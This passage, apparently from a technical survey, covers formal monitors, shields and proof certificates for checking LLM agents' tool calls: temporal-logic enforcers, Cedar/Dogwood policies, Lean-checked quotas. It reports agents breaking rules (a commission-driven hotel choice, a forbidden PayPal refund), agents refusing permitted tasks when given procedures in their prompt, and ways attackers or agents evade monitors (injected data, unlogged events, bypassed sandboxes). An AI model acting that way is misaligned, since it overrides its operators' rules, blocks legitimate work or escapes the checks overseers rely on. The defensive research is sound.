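In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer gives a different reason for checking whole plans. He compares the approach to Java, which verifies compiled code before running it. His agent writes a complete workflow before it reads any emails, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a tool call. A malicious user or tool description could still influence the workflow, so a verifier checks, for example, that no data from the user's inbox can end up in an email to an outside address. In Meijer's examples the agent writes only the workflow, although he describes it as generating the proofs too. He suggests existing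 tools such as Dafny and the solver Z3 for the verification.

An agent that commits to a plan can respond to what it reads only in ways the plan already provides for. Meijer still expects planning to make agents more reliable overall, but acknowledges that nobody has formally measured the effect.

Meijer also shows how a verified plan can do more than the user asked. A model asked to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` may write a workflow that deletes every text file. That workflow satisfies a specification that requires only that those two files be gone. To fix this, Meijer adds a frame condition, a statement of what must stay unchanged, to the description of the deletion tool. The workflow's own specification also needs a frame condition requiring all other files to remain, because otherwise deleting every text file still satisfies it.

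### Scattered premises, hard searches and later audits

An agent's proof also helps when the monitor lacks some of the premises. In the payment server's case, the derivation took only a few steps, and the agent's main contribution was collecting the signed statements.

Sometimes checking whether an action complies requires a long search. Suppose a company lets an agent promise a delivery for today only if the van can still reach every promised address on time. Fifteen addresses can be visited in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and although good algorithms don't try them all, hard cases can still take a long time. If the agent attaches a route that works, the monitor only has to add up the travel times. The route is a witness, a concrete object that makes a claim easy to check. An ordinary program can check this one, so the company would need Lean only if checking the witness required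 reasoning about many cases at once.

Ciliberto and colleagues design their proofs for situations where the agent sees only part of the system's state, and the state can change while the agent is writing its proof. The proof must therefore cover every state compatible with what the agent saw, and every state that could develop from one of those before the call runs.

For example, suppose a company limits its refunds to 2,000 a day in total. The agent sees that today's total is 1,500. The Airlock takes a new reading at regular steps, and other staff can add at most 50 between one reading and the next. If the agent's request stays valid for four steps, the total may have reached 1,700 when the call starts. Allowing another 50 for changes during the call, a refund of 150 requires a proof of:

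> for every total T: if T ≤ 1,700, then T + 150 + 50 ≤ 2,000

The left side is at most 1,900, so the proof is easy, and a monitor could do this sum too. The researchers' example of a self-driving car would be harder for a monitor to handle. It is simple to say that the car must not crash, but much harder to identify in advance every situation in which accelerating or braking leads to a crash. An agent that has found a safe manoeuvre might be able to prove it safe, even though nobody could have written a complete set of rules. This is a much better reason to demand proofs from agents than the travel contract provides, but it concerns controlling a physical system rather than granting permissions.

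Proofs can also give others evidence. The Airlock keeps a log of accepted requests and their proofs, which both parties can read. When the travel agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases a 300-euro fee without asking the family. Koomullil describes an auditor who runs Lean's kernel on a certificate and lists its axioms, without needing access to the language model or its prompts.

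An auditor who has the policy, the request and the facts can evaluate the policy again instead of checking a proof. For an open-source language like Cedar, this is just as easy, and both methods depend on the recorded facts being authentic. A proof is more useful when the original decision took a long search or came from an engine that the auditor can't run.

### Certificates for an agent that deletes files

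Koomullil applies his certificates to an agent that manages files. He draws a trust boundary between the language model and a layer written in Lean. The model can only propose actions in a fixed format, and a small program on the other side of the boundary determines whether they run. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards.

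In an example with invented numbers, a user asks the agent to delete drafts older than 30 days and merge the remaining notes. The precondition for deleting a file is that it exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is in a permitted folder. The agent may delete `old_meeting.md`, which is 52 days old and belongs to the user, but not `team_design.md`, which belongs to the team. Seven of the agent's nine proposed deletions go ahead.

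A complete certificate includes a proof of the postcondition, so it can exist only after the action has run. Only the precondition can prevent a wrongful deletion, and it consists of four simple tests on one file. As with rule A, the proof repeats the evaluation of those tests.

Koomullil tested the preconditions in a small experiment with GPT-5, which worked on five tasks using nine file tools. He had planned to hide malicious instructions in the text the agent read, but GPT-5 refused to follow them more than 95% of the time, so he inserted 18 unsafe proposals, such as reading a private key or deleting someone else's files, directly into the runs. The Lean-based check blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six destructive actions that the agent was entitled to take.

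He had predicted that the Lean-based check would stop at least 95% of the unsafe proposals, but six got through, so it failed his strictest test. Five of the six were deletions within the policy's own limit of five. The sixth moved a recently changed file, which no rule prohibited. The check had applied its rules correctly, but the rules did not prohibit everything he had counted as unsafe.

The experiment is therefore evidence that detailed preconditions work better than a list of patterns. It doesn't test whether proofs help, because an ordinary program checking the same preconditions should have blocked the same 12 proposals.

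### Why an undecidable question doesn't prevent checking

One theoretical result may seem to rule out guarantees about agents altogether. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, prove that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate a given set of permissions. They use the halting problem, Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof goes as follows:

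1. Suppose that a perfect verifier exists.
2. Take any program M and input w, and build an agent that ignores all outside instructions and simulates M on w. If M stops, the agent deletes the root directory, which its permissions forbid. Otherwise it never does.
3. If the verifier classifies this agent as unsafe, M stops on w. If it classifies the agent as safe, M runs forever.
4. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect verifier exists.

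The theorem concerns predicting an agent's behaviour from its description, which a monitor doesn't need to do. Suppose the agent from step 2 has to send every action through a monitor. If M runs forever, the agent never requests the deletion. If M stops, the agent requests it and the monitor denies it. The root directory is safe in both cases, and the monitor doesn't need to determine whether M stops. The same argument applies to every agent, because it depends only on the monitor and on every action passing through it.

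The theorem rules out only a verifier that is right about every agent, so a company can also verify plans. It can require them to be written in a restricted language for which verification always finishes, or refuse any plan that its verifier can't prove safe within a time limit. It will then reject some safe plans.

Shi and colleagues also argue against checking one step at a time. An agent that lists the files in a directory may be preparing to delete them, and they argue that a monitor could detect this only by predicting the rest of the run. But a monitor enforcing a permission policy can allow the listing and deny the deletion when the agent requests it. This works because denial is always safe under such a policy. For example, refusing a refund never breaks rule A. In a self-driving car, however, doing nothing can also cause a crash, so a monitor would have to make sure at every step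 that a safe next step remains. Similarly, before an Airlock contract starts, somebody must prove that the Airlock's own control routine can always keep the contract or end it safely.

The objection is more serious when the policy permits every step. In another of their examples, an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarize meeting notes or to collect password reset links. The monitor allows the reading in both cases because the policy doesn't limit what the agent does with the emails afterwards, not because of undecidability. A rule like rule D would set such a limit.

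### The agent's reasons

In the sample session from Ciliberto and colleagues, the travel agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no recorded rating. The agent requests a rating, which is 5, so it books the Hotel Aurora, which has an 8. The Airlock blocked the self-serving choice without detecting the conflict of interest. If the Belvedere had received a 7, the agent could have proved that booking it complied with the contract, even though it would still have chosen the hotel for the commission.

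A compliance proof also would not show whether someone had manipulated the support agent. The agent might refund 150 to Dana because it found that her parcel never arrived, or because an email from her contained hidden instructions to issue the refund. The request, the policy and the facts about the ticket are identical in both cases, so `rfl` proves compliance in both.

The steps of a proof don't reveal the agent's reasoning either. Ciliberto and his co-authors let a separate program write the proof after the agent has chosen its action, and Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. An overseer who wants to know why the agent paid Dana would have to examine other evidence, such as the emails the agent read before requesting the refund.

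## Rules about order: temporal logic and runtime shields

Rule B, which forbids refunds before an identity check, depends on the order of events. Temporal logic gives such rules an exact meaning, and software can turn a formula into a small state machine that follows a run and detects the first violation. Several research groups have placed these state machines between agents and their tools, and AWS has released a policy language that adds temporal conditions to Cedar.

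### Rule B as a formula and a machine

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of steps. For an agent, each step is one action with its result, and the sequence ends with the session. A formula starts from statements that are true or false at a single step. For rule B these are "refund" (the agent issues a refund at this step) and "verified" (an identity check succeeds at this step). Temporal operators connect the steps:

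- **G p** ("always"): p is true at this step and at every later one.
- **F p** ("eventually"): p is true at this step or at some later one.
- **O p** ("once"): p is true at this step or was true at an earlier one.
- **p W q** ("weak until"): p is true at every step before q first becomes true. If q never becomes true, p is true to the end.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use "weak until" for a rule that an agent must check the distance of a trip before booking it. Rule B has the same form:

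> (not refund) W verified

An equivalent formula looks back from each refund:

> G (refund → O verified)

The ordinary "until" operator would be a mistake here because it also requires q to become true eventually. A session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would then break rule B, since the agent never verifies anyone.

Software can compile any such formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and reads one event at a time. Rule B needs three states:

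| Current state | An identity check succeeds | The agent issues a refund | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verified | Violated | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Each run starts in "Unverified" and complies if it doesn't end in "Violated". Here are a compliant run and a violating one:

| Step | Compliant run | State | Violating run | State |
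|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads Dana's file | Unverified | The agent reads Dana's file | Unverified |
| 2 | The identity check succeeds | Verified | The identity check fails | Unverified |
| 3 | The agent refunds 150 | Verified | The agent refunds 150 | Violated |
| 4 | The agent emails Dana | Verified | A new identity check succeeds | Violated |

The check at step 4 succeeds too late, because the run has already violated the rule. The automaton stores only its current state, so the work per event doesn't grow with the length of the run. Automata for other common rules are just as small. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that checks agent workflows and compiles "never do a" into an automaton with two states and "a until b" into one with three.

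If one session can involve several customers, verifying Dana must not unlock refunds to Mallory. First-order temporal logic can express this because its formulas can refer to data:

> for every customer c: G (refund(c) → O verified(c))

The monitor then keeps a separate state for each customer. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so a company can require an identity check within the last hour. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent export data only within 24 hours of consent. The paper's monitor accepts an export 12 hours after consent and rejects the same export after 48 hours.

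### Monitors, enforcers and shields

The outcome at step 3 of the violating run depends on how the company uses the automaton. A monitor in the narrow sense only reports the violation, after the money has gone. An enforcer checks the proposed refund before the tool runs and denies it. Anderson's reference monitor is an enforcer in this sense. The denied call never becomes part of the run, so the automaton stays in "Unverified" and the agent can still verify Dana and try again. A shield can also replace the refund with a compliant action, such as the missing identity check.

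Shields come from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that satisfy a temporal formula whatever their environment does. Building a whole system this way is rarely practical. In 2015, Bloem and others proposed building only a small component that watches an existing system and corrects its outputs when they would break the specification. Alshiekh and others applied this to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield either removes unsafe actions from the learner's options or replaces an unsafe action after the learner chooses it.

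A good shield has to look ahead. Suppose the company adds two rules. After marking a ticket as fraudulent, the agent must never refund it, and after promising a refund, the agent must eventually pay it:

> G (fraud → G not refund) and G (promise → F refund)

The agent marks ticket 4471 as fraudulent and then tries to promise Dana a refund on it. After the promise, each rule could still be satisfied on its own, but no sequence of later actions could satisfy both. An enforcer that checks the rules separately would therefore allow the promise and then block the refund, while a shield that checks them together would block the promise.

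### What watching one run can enforce

Schneider showed in 2000 that an enforcer that watches a single run and stops it can enforce only safety properties. Any violation of a safety property occurs within a finite part of the run, and nothing later can undo it. Rule B is a safety property because the agent violates it as soon as it issues an unverified refund. The enforcer can prevent the violation by denying that refund.

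"Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email" is different:

> G (refund → F confirmation)

After a refund without a confirmation email, the agent could still send the email at the next step, so there is never a step at which the enforcer should block an action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore distinguishes a formula that is false so far from one that is false however the run continues. The system blocks only in the second case. When the session ends, it reminds the agent of any outstanding duty and records a failure if the agent still doesn't perform it.

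To get closer to enforcing such a promise, a company can treat ending the session as an action, as Anand and colleagues do, and refuse it while a duty is open. They also limit the number of calls, since an agent could otherwise continue forever. The company can also set a deadline. "Send the confirmation within the next three actions" is a safety property, and both *Agentproof* and *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents' skills, have a special form for such rules. At the deadline, the enforcer can refuse every action except the confirmation. But it still can't make the agent act, so if the program crashes after the refund, Dana gets no email. For a confirmation, the simplest solution is to have the refund tool send it.

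Watching one run also can't establish properties that compare several runs. Suppose the text of an email to an outsider must not depend on anything in Dana's file. Testing this directly requires comparing the actual run with the run that would have happened if the file had been different, but the enforcer has access only to the actual run. It can instead apply a stricter rule, such as blocking every outside email once the agent has read the file, but this also blocks harmless emails.

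### Checking a tool call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built an enforcer called Agent-C that intervenes before the model has finished its turn. In its rule language, rule B could look like this:

```
Before(
  refund(customer = c1), True,
  f: verify_identity(customer = c2),
  c1 == c2 && output(f) == "verified"
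)
```

The word `True` means that the rule applies to every refund. The last line requires the earlier check to concern the same customer and to have succeeded. For each tool call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C looks up any stored data that the rules mention, such as who owns an order.
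3. It adds the call to the recorded run and asks the SMT solver Z3 whether any continuation satisfies all the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, and the model writes another.
5. After a fixed number of failures, the agent receives an error message instead.

Because the solver checks all the rules together, Agent-C should block the promise on the fraudulent ticket. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver runs out of time. An "allow" from Agent-C is easier to check than a "no solution" answer in policy analysis, because the solver can output the compliant continuation it found and a simple program could test it against the rules.

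With open-weight models, Agent-C can rewind the model's output to the start of the faulty call. Commercial providers don't allow this, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models. With the small model Qwen3-8B, rewinding reduced output tokens (word fragments) by 40% on retail tasks and 54% on airline tasks.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. It has 115 retail tasks, to which they added 17 in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules:

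| Model | Agent-C | Complied with the rules | Completed the task and complied | Caused harm when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 93% | 77% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | No | 92% | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 100% | 74% | 0% |

In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to her PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its instructions required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

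An enforcer should achieve full compliance by design, provided the formulas express the rules correctly. The completion rates are more informative, because they show that blocking calls did not stop the agents from doing their work. However, the gains were small for the two commercial models, both from 2025. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed slightly fewer with Agent-C (36%) than with a rival rule language called AgentSpec (39%), though it broke the rules in about a fifth of the AgentSpec runs. Agent-C also slowed Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds per ordinary task without any safeguard to 480.

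Kamath and colleagues also prove that a compliant run stays compliant when a call approved by Agent-C is added to it. They wrote the proof by hand, and no proof assistant has checked it. The proof covers their algorithm but not the program that implements it.

### Shields that suggest the next step

An agent that receives only "denied" may propose the same call repeatedly. Anand and colleagues designed their shield, MENTOR, to tell the agent what to do instead. A language model first translates a company's written manual into temporal formulas and rules about call arguments, a step that can introduce errors.

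MENTOR treats the formulas as a game on a graph. The agent chooses a tool call, the environment chooses the result, and each position in the graph records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. An algorithm runs once for each manual and marks the calls at each position that break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, as well as the calls that bring the agent closer to completing its duties.

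In the running example, an employee asks for a trip from Toronto to Chicago, and the agent immediately tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule that the agent must check the distance first, and suggests the exact call to make. If the agent later tries to book business class without an urgent reason, an SMT solver finds a permitted value for the class argument, and MENTOR suggests economy. The agent can't end the session until it has made a booking or reached the limit on calls.

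This "prompt shield" relies on the agent to follow the advice. With open-weight models, MENTOR can also act as a "token shield", which sets the probability of unsafe tool names to zero as the model writes and makes useful ones more likely. The two versions resemble the two kinds of shield in reinforcement learning, which act either after the learner chooses or before.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs complied with the manual and completed the task. With the prompt shield, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 21% to 40% on retail tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 55% to 64% on airline tasks, but its increase from 23% to 26% on retail tasks was well within the margin of error. Llama 3.1, a much weaker model, went from 0% to 76% on banking tasks with the prompt shield and from 0% to 43% with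 the token shield.

These rates are far below 100% partly because they also measure whether the agent finishes the job. But MENTOR's verdicts depend on a second language model, which reads the task description and any tool results written in ordinary prose. If this model misreads a distance of 400 km as more than 500 km, the shield will apply the wrong rule even though its logic is correct.

### Separating the agent's faults from the environment's

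Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee the agent must meet. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization data and require the agent to stay within the authorized refund limit. If the data are invalid, the system reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

Their system, ContrAgent, simplifies the formula after each event to what the rest of the run must satisfy, instead of constructing the whole automaton in advance. For rule B, a successful identity check reduces the formula to "true", and an unverified refund reduces it to "false". ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it can report which one failed, but it would probably allow the promise on the fraudulent ticket. Xiao and colleagues test the whole collection of contracts for conflicts beforehand,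 but that test would not catch this case, because a session without any promises satisfies both rules.

They compared ContrAgent with other safeguards on SOPBench, a benchmark in which some tasks are permitted and others forbidden. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each of seven areas:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
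| The procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Agents with the procedure in their prompt often refused tasks that it permitted, and they did so more often as the number of rules increased. ContrAgent avoided this problem and added only about 0.14 seconds per task. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the benchmark favours formal rules because it supplies its procedures in a structured form that converts easily into contracts.

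Xiao and colleagues also applied contracts to recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Depending on the area, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but it never did so without breaking at least one rule. In 97% to 99% of its successful runs, it broke a fairly minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A count of violations is therefore of little use to an overseer who doesn't know which rules the agent broke.

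### Conditions on earlier events in Dogwood

Cedar's rules can't refer to earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a new language from Brooker, Tassarotti and Tristan at AWS that adds this ability. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Following an example in AWS's *Temporal policies*, rule B could look like this:

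```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"VerifyIdentity"::response{
      input.customer: context.input.recipient,
      output.verified: true
    }
};
```

The operator `formerly within 1h` is the metric version of "once". The lines in the inner brackets require that the earlier check succeeded and was for the customer who will receive the refund. Another operator, `since`, requires that a condition has held ever since some event. A company could use it to cancel the verification when another person joins the chat. Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts.

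For each request, the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the recorded events, puts the result into a field of the request's context, and leaves the decision to Cedar. A company using plain Cedar has to write its own code to keep the history, and the interpreter replaces that code. Cedar's theorems about decisions still apply to the last step, but they don't cover how the interpreter evaluates the history.

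Policy authors also have to choose between a request and its response, which Dogwood treats as separate events. Rule B has to use the response because a request for an identity check doesn't establish that the check succeeded. For a spending limit, it is safer to use requests. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

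In AWS's hosted service, the history covers only one session, and the calling program supplies the session's identifier. This is safe for rule B, because a new session starts with no identity checks and the engine denies refunds until the agent verifies the customer again. It is unsafe for a rule that forbids outside emails after the agent has read a customer's file, because the new session has no record of the reading and the engine would allow the email. Time windows also can't exceed 24 hours, so the service can't enforce a rule about what an agent did last week.

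Dogwood's main drawback for an overseer is that temporal conditions don't work with Cedar's automated analysis, which AWS gives as its reason for creating a separate language. Part of that analysis may still be possible, because each temporal condition becomes a field in the context. An analyst could treat the field as an unknown and use a solver to determine whether the policy ever allows a refund when the field is false. But this analysis would miss relationships between these fields, such as the fact that a check within the last hour is also a check within the last day.

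AWS uses the Dogwood engine in Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that run on a user's own computer. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), the sandbox sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one history. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. If the user grants the agent direct access to files, that access bypasses the policy engine and its history. Brooker acknowledges that the design has a larger trusted computing base than some alternatives, because it includes complicated code such as interpreters, where a bug could let an agent bypass the policy.

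Another service, Greenlight, uses a language model to draft rules for these products and automated reasoning to flag conflicts between the rules, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Before accepting a new rule, teams can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

### What recorded runs leave out

A temporal rule works only if the record contains the events it mentions. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on runs that other researchers had already published. They wrote five general rules in first-order temporal logic, each of which requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data or sending money. They applied the rules with an existing monitor called MonPoly.

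On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text an agent reads, the rules flagged 70% of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29% of 123 harmless runs, far too many for a system that blocks actions. These false alarms came from a gap in the data, not from the logic. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval, so the rule "a risky action needs an earlier approval" flags every risky action, as a list of forbidden tools would. Likewise, if a company's log omitted identity checks, the automaton for rule B would never leave "Unverified" and would reject every refund.

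AgentDojo has no approvals because the user writes only one message, at the start. STAC, a set of 483 attacks that each use a chain of calls, has longer conversations, but the user grants permission before the harmful step in only three of them. In 52% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything, but τ-bench doesn't label any runs as attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules detect. Neither AgentDojo nor STAC records the time of each event. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the session, any approval, and the state before and after.

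The rules became more precise when they could use data contained in the runs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against all transfers flagged 79% of successful attacks and 44% of harmless runs. A rule against only transfers to payees who don't appear in earlier account data flagged 70% of the attacks and 24% of the harmless runs. But an attacker can also add data to a run. When the researchers added one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account, 94% of the flagged runs passed. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. None of the altered runs then passed, and the detection rate stayed the same.

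ContrAgent did much better on AgentDojo, where it reduced the success rate of attacks from 18% to 5% across 22 models and wrongly blocked under 1% of harmless work. However, Xiao and colleagues took the list of legitimate recipients for each task partly from the benchmark's solutions, which a company would not have for a new task. The gap between general and tailored rules is even larger on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules caught 24% of the unsafe records, while contracts that Xiao and colleagues wrote from R-Judge's list of risks caught 87%. Rules written for a particular setting can evidently do far more than general ones, but these results don't establish how well they would work in a different setting.

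### Proofs for verdicts about order

None of these agent systems outputs a proof with its verdict. Researchers in runtime verification, which means checking running programs against formal rules, have produced two kinds of machine-checked evidence that an agent's monitor could use.

One is a proof that the monitor itself is correct, which VeriMon, a version of MonPoly's core, has in the proof assistant Isabelle. Sankar and colleagues proved a similar result in Lean for an evaluator built for agents. When Kekatos and colleagues ran VeriMon on the STAC attacks, it flagged the same 347 of the 483 as MonPoly. This is good evidence that MonPoly applied the formulas correctly, but the missing approvals would limit a proved monitor just as much.

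The other is a proof for each verdict. Basin, Traytel and colleagues have developed monitors for metric temporal logic that output a proof tree, which is a derivation showing why the formula is true or false at a given step. A separate checker, verified in Isabelle, can confirm it. For the refund at step 3 of the compliant run, the proof would contain these steps:

1. At step 2, "verified" is true, because the record contains a successful identity check.
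2. Step 2 comes before step 3, so "O verified" is true at step 3.
3. Therefore "refund → O verified" is true at step 3.

For the violating run, the proof must show that "verified" is false at steps 1, 2 and 3, and that no earlier steps exist. Proving a violation therefore requires covering the whole history up to the refund, whereas a single event is enough to prove that the refund was allowed.

This gives a compliance proof for rule B an advantage that a proof for rule A lacks. An auditor re-evaluating rule B may have to search thousands of events for the identity check. With the proof, the auditor can go straight to that event and authenticate only that part of the record. The agent could also submit the proof to another company's server, along with a statement signed by the identity service, as in proof-carrying authorization. The support company's own enforcer doesn't need the proof,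 because its automaton is already in the state "Verified".

The advantage disappears when a rule also depends on something not having happened. If the verification stops being valid when another person joins the chat, the proof must show that nobody joined between the verification and the refund. The auditor then needs every event in that interval and has to trust that the record is complete.

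## Usage limits and data flow: verified monitors that keep state

Rules C and D can allow an action and later forbid an identical one. After the agent refunds 150 to Dana on ticket 4471, the monitor must deny the same call. Once someone copies part of Dana's file into `notes.txt`, the agent may no longer email `notes.txt` to an outside address. The monitor therefore needs a state, a record it updates after each action it allows. Three states were enough for rule B, but rule C needs a count for each ticket, and rule D needs a record of whose data each file and message contains.

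*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a monitor handles a call. For rule C, the state is the number of refunds on the ticket, and the policy requires this number to be at most 1:

1. The agent proposes a refund, and the monitor holds the call.
2. The monitor works out the state that would follow, in which the count rises from 0 to 1.
3. The policy permits a count of 1, so the monitor saves the new state and the tool runs.
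4. The agent proposes the refund again, which would raise the count to 2. The monitor blocks the call, discards the new state and explains the refusal to the agent. The count stays at 1.

Rules like these seem to be common. *FAVA* (2026) examined the instruction files developers write for coding agents in public GitHub projects and found that permissions often depend on the current state and the order of earlier steps. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may open sensitive medical records only after an authorized supervisor approves. When several agents work together, a single log of their messages is not enough to enforce this rule, because it doesn't record which message led to which action.

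### Quotas in Agenra

A quota limits how many times the agent can use a permission. Agenra, the monitor built by Shivakumar and colleagues, has quotas in its policy language. The application installs a contract for each task before the agent starts. For ticket 4471, a contract that covers rules A and C could look like this:

```
contract refund_4471 {
  resolve owner: ReadTicket(ticket: "4471") -> owner
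  user: [
    ticket.read("4471") { args: [ticket] },
    payment.refund(@owner) {
      args: [recipient, amount]
      quota: 1
      where: { amount: range(1, 200) }
    }
  ]
  application: same
}
```

The `resolve` line creates a placeholder for the ticket's owner. The monitor fills it only from that lookup's result, so an email naming Mallory as the owner has no effect. Until the lookup succeeds, no refund matches the permission. If the company allows a second lookup and it returns a different owner, the monitor invalidates the placeholder for the rest of the task. Each action needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one that limits the whole application. Here the two lists are the same.

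Compiled Lean functions check each call and count it against the quota before the Python program runs the tool. A refund that fails therefore still uses up the quota. This prevents a double payment after a timeout, but someone has to step in if Dana never received the money. The functions that update quota counts and fill placeholders have Lean proofs, and Shivakumar and colleagues show that no count can exceed its quota during a task. The counts reset with each new task, so two tasks that handle the same ticket could each make a refund. To enforce rule C fully, the company has to allow only one task per ticket or keep a record elsewhere that lasts across tasks.

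Agenra's proofs would not cover that separate record. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) models single-use approvals in Lean. In the model, no approval works twice because the list of used approvals only grows. As the paper notes, the model similarly does not show that an actual approval service keeps this list correctly.

### How a wider permission can break a workflow

Companies often change their agents' permissions. With quotas, even a change that only broadens a permission can stop the agent from doing its job.

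In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete A once and B once. The policy has two permissions, in this order:

- Permission 1: delete B, once.
- Permission 2: delete A, once.

For each deletion, the monitor goes down the list and charges the first permission that matches and still has quota left. Someone now widens permission 1 to "delete A or B, once". This changes two of the following three workflows:

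| Workflow | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Allowed: B uses permission 1 and A uses permission 2 | Allowed in the same way |
| Delete A, then B | Allowed: A uses permission 2 and B uses permission 1 | Blocked: A uses permission 1, and permission 2 doesn't cover B |
| Delete A twice | Blocked: the second deletion has no permission left | Allowed: the deletions use permission 1 and then permission 2 |

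The change blocks a legitimate workflow and allows a forbidden one. An analysis that compares policies one request at a time, as Cedar's does, would miss the blocked workflow, because the new policy covers every individual deletion that the old one covered. A tester who tried only "delete B, then A" wouldn't notice a problem either.

A better monitor could save permission 1 for B, but no monitor can always choose correctly without information about the agent's future actions. Suppose one permission allows deleting A or B, another allows deleting A or C, and each works once. The agent deletes A. If the monitor counts the deletion against "A or B", it has to refuse a later request to delete B, and if it counts it against "A or C", it has to refuse one to delete C.

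In *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, Barth and Mitchell (2006) proved that, for the licences music players enforce, any method that chooses which right to use as each action occurs will sometimes refuse an action under a flexible licence even though it allowed the same action under a stricter one. They proposed either limiting licences to a set that avoids this problem or letting the player revise its earlier choices. Agenra keeps the simple first-match rule and instead checks each policy change before the company adopts it.

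### Comparing the old and new ledgers

The check concerns preservation, which means that the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, given the same results from the tools:

> runs allowed by the old policy ⊆ runs allowed by the new policy

Safety is a separate property, which a policy has if it excludes forbidden actions. If the company raises the refund quota from 1 to 2, every existing workflow still works, but the agent can break rule C. A policy that denies everything is safe but preserves no workflow that needs a tool.

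To prove preservation for runs of every length, Agenra compares ledgers. A ledger is the list of permissions together with how often the agent has used each one. A simulation is a set of pairs, each consisting of an old ledger and a new one, that meets two conditions:

1. The set contains the pair in which both ledgers are unused.
2. For any pair in the set, if the old ledger has quota for an action, so does the new one, and charging both gives another pair in the set.

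If such a set exists, the new ledger can match each of the old one's steps in turn, for as long as the run continues.

Suppose that, instead of widening permission 1, the company adds a third permission to delete A once. The numbers below count the uses of each permission in order:

| Uses in the old ledger | Uses in the new ledger |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
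| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Every deletion that the old ledger allows leads from one row of this table to another. From "0, 0", for example, deleting B leads to "1, 0" and deleting A leads to "0, 1", and the new ledger changes in the same way. The four pairs are therefore a simulation, which means the new policy still allows every workflow that the old one did. The new policy also allows a second deletion of A, but a simulation doesn't cover steps that only the new policy allows, so it can't establish safety.

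No simulation exists for the widened permission. After the agent deletes A, the old ledger is "0, 1" and the new one is "1, 0", so only the old ledger still has quota for deleting B.

A Python program proposes the simulation and Lean checks both conditions, so a bad proposal can't lead to a false certificate. General theorems cover three kinds of change without a custom simulation: raising a quota, adding a permission at the end, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never cover the same action. The proofs also cover arguments that no permission restricts, such as the text of an email, without listing every possible text. In timing tests, checking an accepted change usually took between 70 and 142 milliseconds.

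### Results on 51 policy changes

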